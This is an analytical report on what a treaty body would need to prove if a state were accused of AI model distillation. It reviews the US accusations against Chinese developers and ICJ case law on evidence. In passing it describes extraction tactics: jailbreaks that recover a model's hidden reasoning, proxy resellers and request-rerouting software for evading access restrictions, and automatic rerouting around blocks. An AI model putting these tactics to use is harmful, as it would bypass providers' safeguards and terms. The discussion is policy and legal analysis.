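# Standards of proof for AI distillation allegations between states

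## Distillation, treaty violations and what has to be proved

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers commonly use it to give a small, cheap model much of the ability of a large one. It became an issue between states in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and American officials and companies began accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. China rejects the accusation.

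So far the accusers have relied on company policy and American law. No treaty that forbids distillation appears to be in force, so no international body has had to decide whether a state was responsible for it. But researchers have published drafts and plans for AI agreements that would bind the United States, China and others, and any agreement that limits what its parties may train could lead to a dispute over distillation. The hypothetical treaty body that heard the dispute would have to know what the accused state had promised and which facts would break that promise.

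### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil starts with prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or legal questions, that cover what it wants the student to do better. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model automatically. The provider is the company that runs the teacher and sells or limits access to it. Each request and its answer form one exchange, and the provider's logs are its records of exchanges, accounts, payments and network addresses.

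The developer then filters the answers. It can run code against tests, compare the solution of a mathematics problem with a known result, and throw out duplicates, refusals and answers in which the teacher mentions its own name. What survives becomes a training set, on which the developer fine-tunes the student, that is, continues the training of an existing model on a comparatively small and chosen body of examples. Suppose the teacher has answered a prompt x with T tokens (words or parts of words), y₁ to y_T. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters θ so as to reduce the loss

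L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the T tokens and p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student comes to assign high probability to the answers the teacher actually gave. Where those answers include the teacher's written reasoning, the student learns to reproduce the steps along with the result.

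Distillation can also use reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers to a prompt, the teacher grades them, and the training algorithm makes the well-graded answers more probable. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek in effect used Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, as a grader. The student's training set need not contain any of the teacher's sentences, because only scores pass from one model to the other. A rule against training on a teacher's outputs therefore covers this method only if it counts scores as outputs.

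Distillation leaves evidence in several places. The provider's logs record the exchanges with its model, and the developer's own files record the filtering and training. The result shows in the student model's behaviour, which anyone with access to the model can test. An accuser can therefore usually see the exchanges and the result, but has to infer the filtering and training.

### Breach of contract and breach of treaty

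Distillation is not improper in itself. A company may distil its own large model into a smaller one, or buy permission to distil somebody else's. Just Security describes the technique as well established and often legitimate. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also concede that distillation can be legitimate in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the advisory that sets out their case against six Chinese companies. They object to how the companies gained access and for what purpose. The companies allegedly bypassed regional restrictions, partly through proxy resellers (services that pass customers' requests to a model through accounts they control), and so broke the providers' terms of use.

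Terms of use are a contract between a company and its customer. If the customer breaks them, the provider can close the account or sue. The customer's home state is not a party to that contract, and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. It would also be odd for a treaty simply to adopt the providers' terms as its rule, because a company could then change a foreign government's obligations by revising its terms.

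The legal status of unauthorised distillation is unsettled even in American law. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets, and says that unauthorised access with fraudulent credentials may be a better basis for a criminal charge. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recommended in May 2025 that Congress create new offences for intentional distillation in breach of terms of service. His recommendation suggests that existing statutes do not clearly cover the conduct.

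### What the draft agreements provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text in fifteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft centres on limits on computation. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and require parties to report runs above 10²² operations in advance and obtain approval for them.

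The draft has no rule on distillation, though parts of it would affect the practice. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The advance report must contain all the training data, so inspectors could in principle find outputs from another company's model there. Using them would violate the agreement only if its technical body had left distillation off its list of approved techniques.

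Many distillation runs would be too small to require a report. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For a student model with 30 billion active parameters and a training set of 10 billion tokens (ten million answers of a thousand tokens each), one pass takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a fifth of the reporting threshold.

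Scher and colleagues set out a detailed procedure for handling suspected non-compliance but specify almost nothing about the standard of proof. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If doubts remain, the matter goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can order an inspection of a suspected site on "credible information", with access within 24 hours, and can determine that a violation occurred. It acts by consensus, and if that rule covers findings of violation, as the wording suggests, either of the two states could block a finding against itself. Yet a single party could take "protective actions", including military strikes as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of prohibited work aimed at superintelligence.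 The draft does not define how credible the evidence must be.

Other researchers have concentrated on the means of checking. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
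- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

A ban on learning from another party's outputs would be a rule about data. Most of the problem of verifying rules on models, data and code can be reduced to establishing which of these a developer used and then testing them. Doing this would supply the evidence missing from a distillation case, which is whether the developer trained on the other party's outputs. However, the technical layers of verification still need a good deal of research. States could set up the layers that depend on people sooner, but it is uncertain how effective they would be.

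In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say that one reason so much of this literature is about chips is that hardware is physical and countable, whereas a state can hardly ever demonstrate that nobody has copied a body of data. They also note in passing that encrypting what leaves a data centre would not stop an outsider from extracting a model's abilities through ordinary queries. Distillation is close to the worst case for a regime based on counting chips, because it needs comparatively little computation and its essential input is text.

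The older proposals also emphasize computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes the limit in its title, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses computation thresholds as a stand-in for danger. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves how to handle violations to future research.

### A model clause and its four elements

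None of these texts supplies a rule against which a treaty body could test an accusation of distillation. The following model clause is this report's own assumption and comes from no treaty or draft:

> A party shall not train a covered model on the outputs of another party's covered model without authorisation, or knowingly allow such training in its territory.

A covered model is one that an annex to the treaty identifies, by name or by the computation that went into it. Outputs include text, code, images, written reasoning and grades. Authorisation means permission from the provider. To find a violation the treaty body would have to be satisfied of four elements:

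1. A developer obtained outputs of the teacher in volume.
2. It used them to train the student.
3. It had no authorisation, and both models are covered.
4. The state did this itself, or knowingly allowed it in its territory.

The clause does not mention volume, but it would be unworkable without a minimum number of exchanges or tokens. Text written by AI models is all over the public web, so a developer that gathers web pages will pick up some of a teacher's answers without having asked for any (contamination). A minimum would keep unavoidable contamination outside the rule. Since large users can spread their requests over many accounts, the accuser must also show that the accounts belong together and which developer was behind them (company attribution).

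Proof that a developer obtained a rival model's outputs does not prove that it trained on them. Companies also use rival models to write software or to compare the rival's product with their own. The advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI itself reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for internal software work, which may well breach a contract but is not model training.

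The same advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released the first versions of both by January 2025, and the two American models came out in the second half of that year, so the allegation about them can be true only of later versions of R1 and V3.

The accuser must show that the use was unauthorised, and the provider's terms are evidence of what the provider permitted. The relevant version is presumably the one in force at the time of the exchange. Authorisation can differ between models in a single accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI name GPT-oss-20b among the models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI allegedly distilled, but OpenAI published that model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under a permissive licence. Training on its outputs would therefore seem to be authorised, and a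 careful accuser would leave it off the list. Authorisation is also harder to judge when a customer uses a cloud platform, because the customer may have valid permission from the platform but none directly from the provider.

A treaty case, unlike a commercial one, requires proof that the state either carried out the training itself or knowingly allowed it in its territory. The rules of state responsibility govern when a company's conduct counts as the state's own. The American agencies write that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is relevant to whether China knowingly allowed them but is not an allegation that it ordered them. The words "in its territory" leave a gap when companies train abroad. Just Security reports that Chinese laboratories have carried training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. If a private company distilled a model there,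 the clause on knowingly allowing training would apply to the host state, and only if that state was a party to the treaty. Negotiators could close the gap by extending the clause to companies under a party's jurisdiction, wherever they train.

### Standard of proof, burden of proof and likelihood ratio

The standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. Civil courts in many countries require the fact to be more likely than not, and criminal courts require much more. Administrative action can require less than either. For example, the US Commerce Department may restrict exports to a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history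 has been perfectly verifiable. They regard the necessary degree of certainty about compliance as a political choice, which negotiators have to weigh against cost, delay and the exposure of secrets.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not established. It ordinarily lies with whoever makes the allegation, but a treaty can shift it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does this on one point by presuming that unauthorised AI development exceeding the treaty's training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove that aim. Baker and colleagues mention a related device from nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate with verification can itself create a presumption of violation. This resembles what lawyers call an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withholds evidence it controls.

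Who bears the burden of proof could decide the outcome of a distillation case. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show that something exists by producing it, while showing that something does not exist may take a great deal of evidence and still leave doubt. A state would face the harder task if it had to prove that no developer in its territory ever trained on a foreign model's outputs. It could open one company's training records and still be unable to rule out an undeclared data set.

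A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a single piece of evidence. It is the probability of finding that evidence if the allegation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the allegation is false. The treaty body combines it with its earlier view by multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the treaty body initially thinks it as likely as not that a developer distilled its student from a certain teacher, which is odds of 1 to 1. A test then shows that the student sometimes introduces itself by the teacher's name. In this invented example, 40% of distilled students do this, as do 10% of undistilled students, perhaps because of contamination. The likelihood ratio is 40/10 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability of distillation becomes 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

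The 80% depends on the treaty body's starting odds as well as on the test. If the treaty body had started at odds of 1 to 9, the same result would have raised them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the accuser bears the burden of proof and the standard is more likely than not, the same evidence would establish use in training at 80% but not at 31%.

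## The accusations against Chinese developers since January 2025

If the United States took its complaint to the treaty body, it could attach nearly two years of published accusations. The earliest are statements to the press about one company, DeepSeek. In the most recent official accusation, three security agencies accuse six companies. Some accusers allege only that a developer obtained a rival's outputs, while others allege that it trained on them. Few mention the Chinese state.

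### January 2025: OpenAI, Microsoft and David Sacks

DeepSeek's R1 appeared to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million. Shortly after its release, OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek but did not publish them. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, later described the allegation more strongly, reporting that both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT. The treaty body would do better to work from the original statements.

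A more concrete allegation came from Microsoft, which Gizmodo describes as OpenAI's largest backer. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data out through OpenAI's API. The timing is consistent with DeepSeek's release of V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. If the observation is right, it is some evidence that a developer obtained outputs in volume. But the public has not been told how much data was taken, which accounts were used or how the researchers connected these people with DeepSeek.

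David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the most direct claim. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", according to an Associated Press report carried by WYSU, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). His claim covers both accessing OpenAI's models and training on their outputs. Sacks did not produce the evidence, and it is unclear whether he got it from OpenAI, Microsoft or an intelligence agency. The treaty body would need to know, because if he got it from either company, his statement adds nothing to that company's own.

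Nolan (2025), writing in *Fortune* that same month, noted that OpenAI had hidden o1's actual chain of thought (its written reasoning) from users, though the model's step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival. Nolan thought that without access to DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done with any answers it collected.

Later accusers have treated these statements as better supported than they were. In his testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) wrote that independent reporting had corroborated the claims about DeepSeek. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that OpenAI was investigating whether DeepSeek had used its models, and Nolan's article, whose headline attributes the charge to the "White House AI czar",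 Sacks. Both articles report what an accuser said, so a treaty body that gave each its own likelihood ratio would be counting the same accusation twice.

### The House report of April 2025

The first official finding came on 16 April 2025 in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Committee members from both parties called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model.

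CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* describes the evidence the House Select Committee on the CCP had. In meetings, leaders of the American AI industry told members that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts with leading American models. An OpenAI executive, whom the committee did not name, wrote that an internal review had caught DeepSeek employees circumventing the guardrails of OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning. According to a second committee report a year later, OpenAI also told the committee that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's own models.

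This evidence at least outlines a case. The aliases and payments bear on company attribution and authorisation. The extracted reasoning bears on whether DeepSeek obtained outputs, and the resemblance bears on whether it trained on them. Outside researchers can check the resemblance, and some have compared the style of DeepSeek's models with that of others. The rest depends on the word of OpenAI and the other companies, since the public has seen neither the internal review nor the payment records. OpenAI is DeepSeek's competitor as well as the alleged victim, but its testimony still has value because nobody else holds the records of its service. A treaty body would nevertheless want the executive's name, the review itself and a chance for China to question both.

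The two parties on the committee announced the finding with different degrees of confidence. The Republican majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states that DeepSeek "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". The Democratic minority's, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), keeps the word "likely". By April 2026 the committee was also using a softer legal label. Its second report refers to a violation of the companies' terms of service and concedes that some of the conduct it calls stealing "exploits newer seams that existing law does not always reach cleanly". The model clause would avoid this difficulty for the accuser because its only test is whether the provider gave permission.

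The amount DeepSeek allegedly took is also unclear. Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw large volumes of data leave. Mahmood, citing DeepSeek's paper on R1, thinks the company's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. But he also writes that there was enough distillation for V3 to often identify itself as ChatGPT. Under the model clause, the amount could decide the case. Five thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each would total 50 million tokens, and negotiators might well set the minimum volume higher.

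### OpenAI's memo and the second House report

OpenAI returned to the committee on 12 February 2026 with a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026).

The memo describes the method in more detail than anything OpenAI had published in 2025. Just Security quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to query American models and collect the outputs "in programmatic ways", and FDD adds that they went through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. The use of these intermediaries is evidence that DeepSeek knew it had no permission. The treaty body would still want to ask how OpenAI knows about code written inside DeepSeek, because a provider's logs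 record incoming requests, not the program that sent them.

OpenAI also widened the accusation, saying it had seen activity consistent with distillation from "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories, and a little from Russia. According to Mahmood, it reported that distillers now used its models to filter data and imitate human feedback as well as to write training examples. Imitated feedback falls under the model clause, which counts grades as outputs. It is less clear whether filtering does. If a developer uses the teacher model only to choose among texts it already has, none of the model's own sentences enters the training set, and the accuser would have to argue that a verdict of "keep" or "discard" is a grade.

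In part of the memo, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek was collecting outputs to train R1's successor. That model had not been released, so outsiders could not yet test it for signs of distillation. Before a release, an accuser can prove access and perhaps intent, but cannot offer evidence from the model itself.

Anthropic and Google also made disclosures that month. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and published counts of exchanges and fraudulent accounts. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models but did not identify the company behind it.

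In its second report (April 2026), the House Select Committee on the CCP traced much of the reseller trade to two free programs, One API and New API, which intercept requests to a model and reroute them. Developers had copied and modified the two repositories about 11,000 times. One reseller, CloseAI, advertises "model distillation training" as a use of its service and lists banned accounts, card fees and bandwidth among the costs that make up its prices. The committee says CloseAI's customers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Peking University.

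Readers can check this part of the file, unlike most of it, because the committee cites public code and archived web pages. The evidence shows that a Chinese developer could easily have bought access to American models despite the restrictions, but not which developer did or for what purpose. Alibaba's staff, for example, might have used CloseAI for programming help. The committee says in an endnote that it has not confirmed whether the providers had attributed abuse to each of the services it describes.

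The committee also points out that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and concludes that entities answerable to the Chinese state can read it. This is one of the few arguments in the file about the state's role, but a state that can read a company's traffic may still not know that the company is distilling.

### The White House memorandum and the State Department cable

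The White House joined the accusers on 23 April 2026, when its Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. According to the memorandum, the campaigns rely on tens of thousands of proxy accounts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that induce a model to disregard its restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls the memorandum the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

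The government expressed different degrees of certainty in different statements. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in NSTM-4 the government says it has information indicating that the campaigns are under way. In a post on X that MeriTalk quotes, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the United States "has evidence" of them. A treaty body could use the memorandum as a signed and dated formal statement of the American position. As proof of the facts, it is only as strong as the information behind it, some of which may come from the companies. For example, its figure for proxy accounts is of the same order as the 24,000 that Anthropic had published two months earlier.

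Kratsios conceded that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026), and China could use this concession. It would not be a defence under the model clause, which forbids the training whether or not it works well. But it makes performance comparisons less useful as evidence, because a distilled student should score somewhat below its teacher, and so should a model that a competent developer trained independently with fewer chips.

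The memorandum also promises to share information with American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help the companies coordinate, work out best practices with them and explore ways of holding the distillers accountable. This is sensible as defence and may well be necessary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that picking out unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests is like searching for needles "in an enormous haystack", and that coordination among the laboratories could help. But once the agencies and the companies pool what they know, a tribunal can no longer treat a later statement by one as independent confirmation of a statement by the other, unless each can show which findings it made before the exchange.

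Congress was meanwhile considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, under which the government would make findings about named companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, keep a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

Collins, in *'Extraction and distillation'*, reports that a State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The cable instructs diplomats to raise the matter with their foreign counterparts. Its stated purpose is to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", and it adds no published evidence. A diplomatic message can still have legal weight as notice to the state that receives it. If American diplomats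 gave Beijing the names of the companies, the dates and the accounts, China would find it much harder to claim later that it had not known. A general warning to third countries about Chinese models would not have that effect.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued the most detailed of the accusations. They also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, although Anthropic had already accused Alibaba-affiliated operators in June. The agencies issued the document as a cybersecurity advisory, which warns companies about a threat and recommends defences, and did not write it to satisfy a court.

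In the section on attribution, the agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on twelve models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They list eighteen models for Moonshot AI, and name Claude Fable 5 as the teacher for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o as the teacher for Kimi K2. In late 2025, Alibaba allegedly used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen family, and MiniMax allegedly used Claude and Gemini models for M2. StepFun's Step 4 allegedly benefited from nine American models between late 2025 and early 2026. The agencies also allege that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

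An accusation that names a teacher, a student and a period can be tested. An expert can compare Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic can search its logs for the months in question. Some of the entries are too imprecise for this. The one on Alibaba refers to "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet" without version numbers, and DeepSeek's list contains a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", by which the agencies presumably mean versions of GPT-4.1. Moonshot AI's list of eighteen teachers may contain only seventeen different models, because Nano Banana is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which appears separately. This imprecision matters to a treaty body, which has to match every teacher with an entry in the annex of covered models and check that the developer could have used that model at the time alleged. The second check is a particular problem with DeepSeek's list.

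The individual charges have little support. In the entries on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, the agencies state as fact that the company distilled the listed models, but they provide no log extracts, account identifiers or results of tests on the student models. The only footnote in DeepSeek's entry cites the company's own technical report on V3. It supports the sentence about the publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The footnote has no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled anything.

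The agencies may know much more than they published. They list the capabilities that DeepSeek was after, including "API rule-driven tasks" and "Writing using CoT drafts" (CoT stands for chain of thought). These read like labels from an internal task list, and if they are, the agencies have seen documents from inside the company. This is a guess, and a treaty body could give the labels weight only if the United States said how it obtained them.

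The tactics in the advisory are more informative about purpose. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they include jailbreaks for recovering reasoning that the provider hides, in which the user asks the model to imagine how it reached an answer and write out the steps. Operators also switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked the first. Thousands of reconstructed chains of thought would be useful to a company training a reasoning model, but not to one that only wanted help with its software. Logs showing that one of the six firms had sent such prompts in bulk would therefore be fairly good circumstantial evidence that it used the answers for training.

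The NSA, CISA and FBI claim more than they need when they conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development work. The campaigns involved millions of exchanges, but establishing how central these were would also require knowing how much other data the companies used and how much each part contributed. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that the gain from a given campaign is difficult to measure from the outside. Under the model clause, the United States could drop the "critical core" claim, because training a covered student on a sufficient volume of outputs would be a breach even if it had made little difference to the result.

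On the role of the state the agencies go no further than likely government awareness.

### The accusations compared

The table's last column lists the elements of the model clause that each accusation addresses, whether or not the evidence would establish them.

| Accuser | Assertion | Support made public | Not public | Elements addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025 | Signs that DeepSeek distilled its models | None | The signs themselves | Outputs obtained, training use |
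| Microsoft, on events in 2024 | People linked to DeepSeek withdrew large volumes of data | Brief accounts in the press | Volume, accounts, basis for the link | Outputs obtained |
| David Sacks, January 2025 | DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models | None | The "substantial evidence" | Outputs obtained, training use |
| House Select Committee on the CCP, April 2025 | Distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely" | Summary of industry statements, quotations from OpenAI | OpenAI's review, payment records, text comparisons | Outputs obtained, training use, authorisation |
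| OpenAI, February 2026 | DeepSeek continues through routers and resellers, and others do the same | Description of methods | Logs and accounts | Outputs obtained, training use, authorisation |
| House Select Committee on the CCP, April 2026 | Resellers give Chinese developers access for distillation | Public code, archived web pages | Which developer bought what | Outputs obtained, authorisation, state role by inference |
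| White House (NSTM-4), April 2026 | Entities mainly in China run industrial-scale campaigns | General description | The underlying information | Outputs obtained, training use, authorisation |
| State Department cable, 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax distilled American models | None | The underlying information | Outputs obtained, training use |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six companies distilled listed American models | Periods, names of models, tactics | Basis for the company entries | All four, with the state only "likely" aware |

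### What the file lacked in 2025 and what 2026 added

At the end of 2025, a treaty body could hardly have begun to assess the accusations. The published case concerned one developer and relied mainly on one provider. Nobody had said how many exchanges were involved, so the body could not have checked whether they met a minimum volume.

The disclosures of 2026 added numbers and a second provider with its own logs. Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek is stronger additional evidence than another statement from OpenAI would have been, because the two companies observed different traffic on different systems. The numbers still come from the providers themselves. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, puts the exchanges that Anthropic has attributed to four Chinese companies at more than 44.8 million. Its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier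 Models* labels the figures as allegations that no outsider has verified.

Evidence of training use improved much less. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, relies largely on inference. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not have gone to such trouble unless distillation was worthwhile. It quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. It also notes that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, as some do to American laboratories, so its developers may be getting such data from American models. This evidence makes it more believable that Chinese developers distil, but it does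 not identify a particular student, which the model clause requires.

Performance is also a poor guide to whether a model was distilled. Mahmood argues that Chinese models have stayed a steady few months behind American ones, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. But a competitor could also stay a few months behind by copying the methods in the leaders' papers, without using any of their models' outputs. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. CNAS acknowledges that this could be because those skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into skills that sell.

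According to CNAS, measuring what distillation contributed would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. The treaty body only needs to know whether the outputs were in the training set. The developer's own records could settle that, but the accusations include no such records.

CNAS considers the existing evidence sufficient to treat distillation as a significant strategic threat and argues that policymakers cannot wait for complete information. That may be right for export controls or account bans, which a government can impose on suspicion and later withdraw. Whether the same evidence would justify finding that a state breached a treaty depends on how sure the treaty body must be.

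## Choosing the standard of proof

International law has no general standard of proof for the treaty body to adopt. Courts, arbitrators and inspectorates have each had to choose their own, and these range from "reasonable grounds to believe" to something close to the certainty required in a criminal trial. The standard has tended to rise with the gravity of the charge and the consequences of a finding. Some tribunals have decided cases without saying which standard they used.

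### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Its judges decide by majority, and the judgment binds the losing state, which cannot appeal.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with Yugoslavia in laying them, or had at least known about them. The International Court of Justice (1949) did not consider the first allegation because Britain offered no evidence for it. To show connivance, Britain presented a naval officer who said he had seen sailors load mines onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days before the explosions. The court held that such a grave charge required more certainty than his evidence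 provided.

Britain won on the question of whether Albania knew of the mines. Albania's control of its own waters did not prove that it knew or shift the burden of proof to it, but it kept Britain from getting direct proof. The Court therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait and had fired at passing ships. When Britain swept the mines, Albania complained about the sweeping but not about whoever had laid them. The Court's experts calculated that the minelayers would have been in the area for at least two hours, and on one stretch they must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. The experts also sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian look-out post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. The Court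 concluded that Albania must have known, and later ordered it to pay Britain about £844,000.

Proving training use in a distillation case raises the same difficulty, because the training files are inside the developer's company, in a country whose government decides who may come in and inspect them. On the reasoning in *Corfu Channel*, the United States could ask the treaty body to infer training use from the exchanges and the student model's behaviour, without lowering the standard of proof. The case is less useful for proving the state's knowledge. Anyone at the look-out post could have seen a minelayer, but requests to a model look much like other encrypted traffic, so no similar experiment would show that Beijing must have noticed them.

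In a case half a century later, the Court found the circumstantial evidence insufficient. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and argued that it had acted in self-defence after a missile hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. The International Court of Justice (2003) put the burden of proof on the United States. It said it did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile, because the American claim failed if the evidence did not establish that Iran had fired it.

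The evidence on the missile was poor. The United States had no fragments of it, the Court found the satellite images too unclear, and a Kuwaiti officer's account of a missile passing overhead came ten years after the event. The Court called the evidence about other missiles fired at Kuwait "suggestive, but no more". The United States also cited shipping and intelligence publications that had blamed Iran. The Court answered that many reports may derive from a single source, and are then no stronger as evidence than that source. It would presumably treat press reports of OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek in the same way.

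The evidence on the mine was much better. Searchers had found moored mines in the same area with serial numbers that matched those of other Iranian mines, including some from a captured Iranian vessel. But both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, and the Court found this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A student model that introduces itself by the teacher's name is similar evidence, because contamination of its training data could also explain the name. The American plea of self-defence failed, partly because the Court also thought the attacks unnecessary. The United States still owed Iran nothing, because Iran could not show that the attacks had breached the trade clause on which it had sued.

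Judge Rosalyn Higgins agreed with that outcome but objected to how the Court had handled the evidence. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (Higgins, 2003), she pointed out that the Court had never said what standard the United States had to meet, so nobody could tell why "highly suggestive" was not enough. She thought the evidence on the mine was weighty "on any test", and noted that the Court gave it one paragraph after giving the missile fifteen. The only guidance she could find in earlier cases was a general agreement that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. The losing side could raise the same objection against a treaty body that did not state its standard.

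The International Court of Justice did state a standard in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), in which Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its duties to prevent it and to cooperate with the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Palassis, 2017). It awarded Bosnia no money.

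The model clause has a similar division, because a state can breach it by training a student model itself or by knowingly allowing a company to do so. The treaty body could cite the Bosnian judgment as some authority for requiring less certainty when a state is accused of allowing the training. The judgment gives little support for requiring "fully conclusive" evidence of either breach. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) describes that standard as one the Court reserves for charges of exceptional gravity, and unauthorised training on a competitor's answers is far less grave than genocide.

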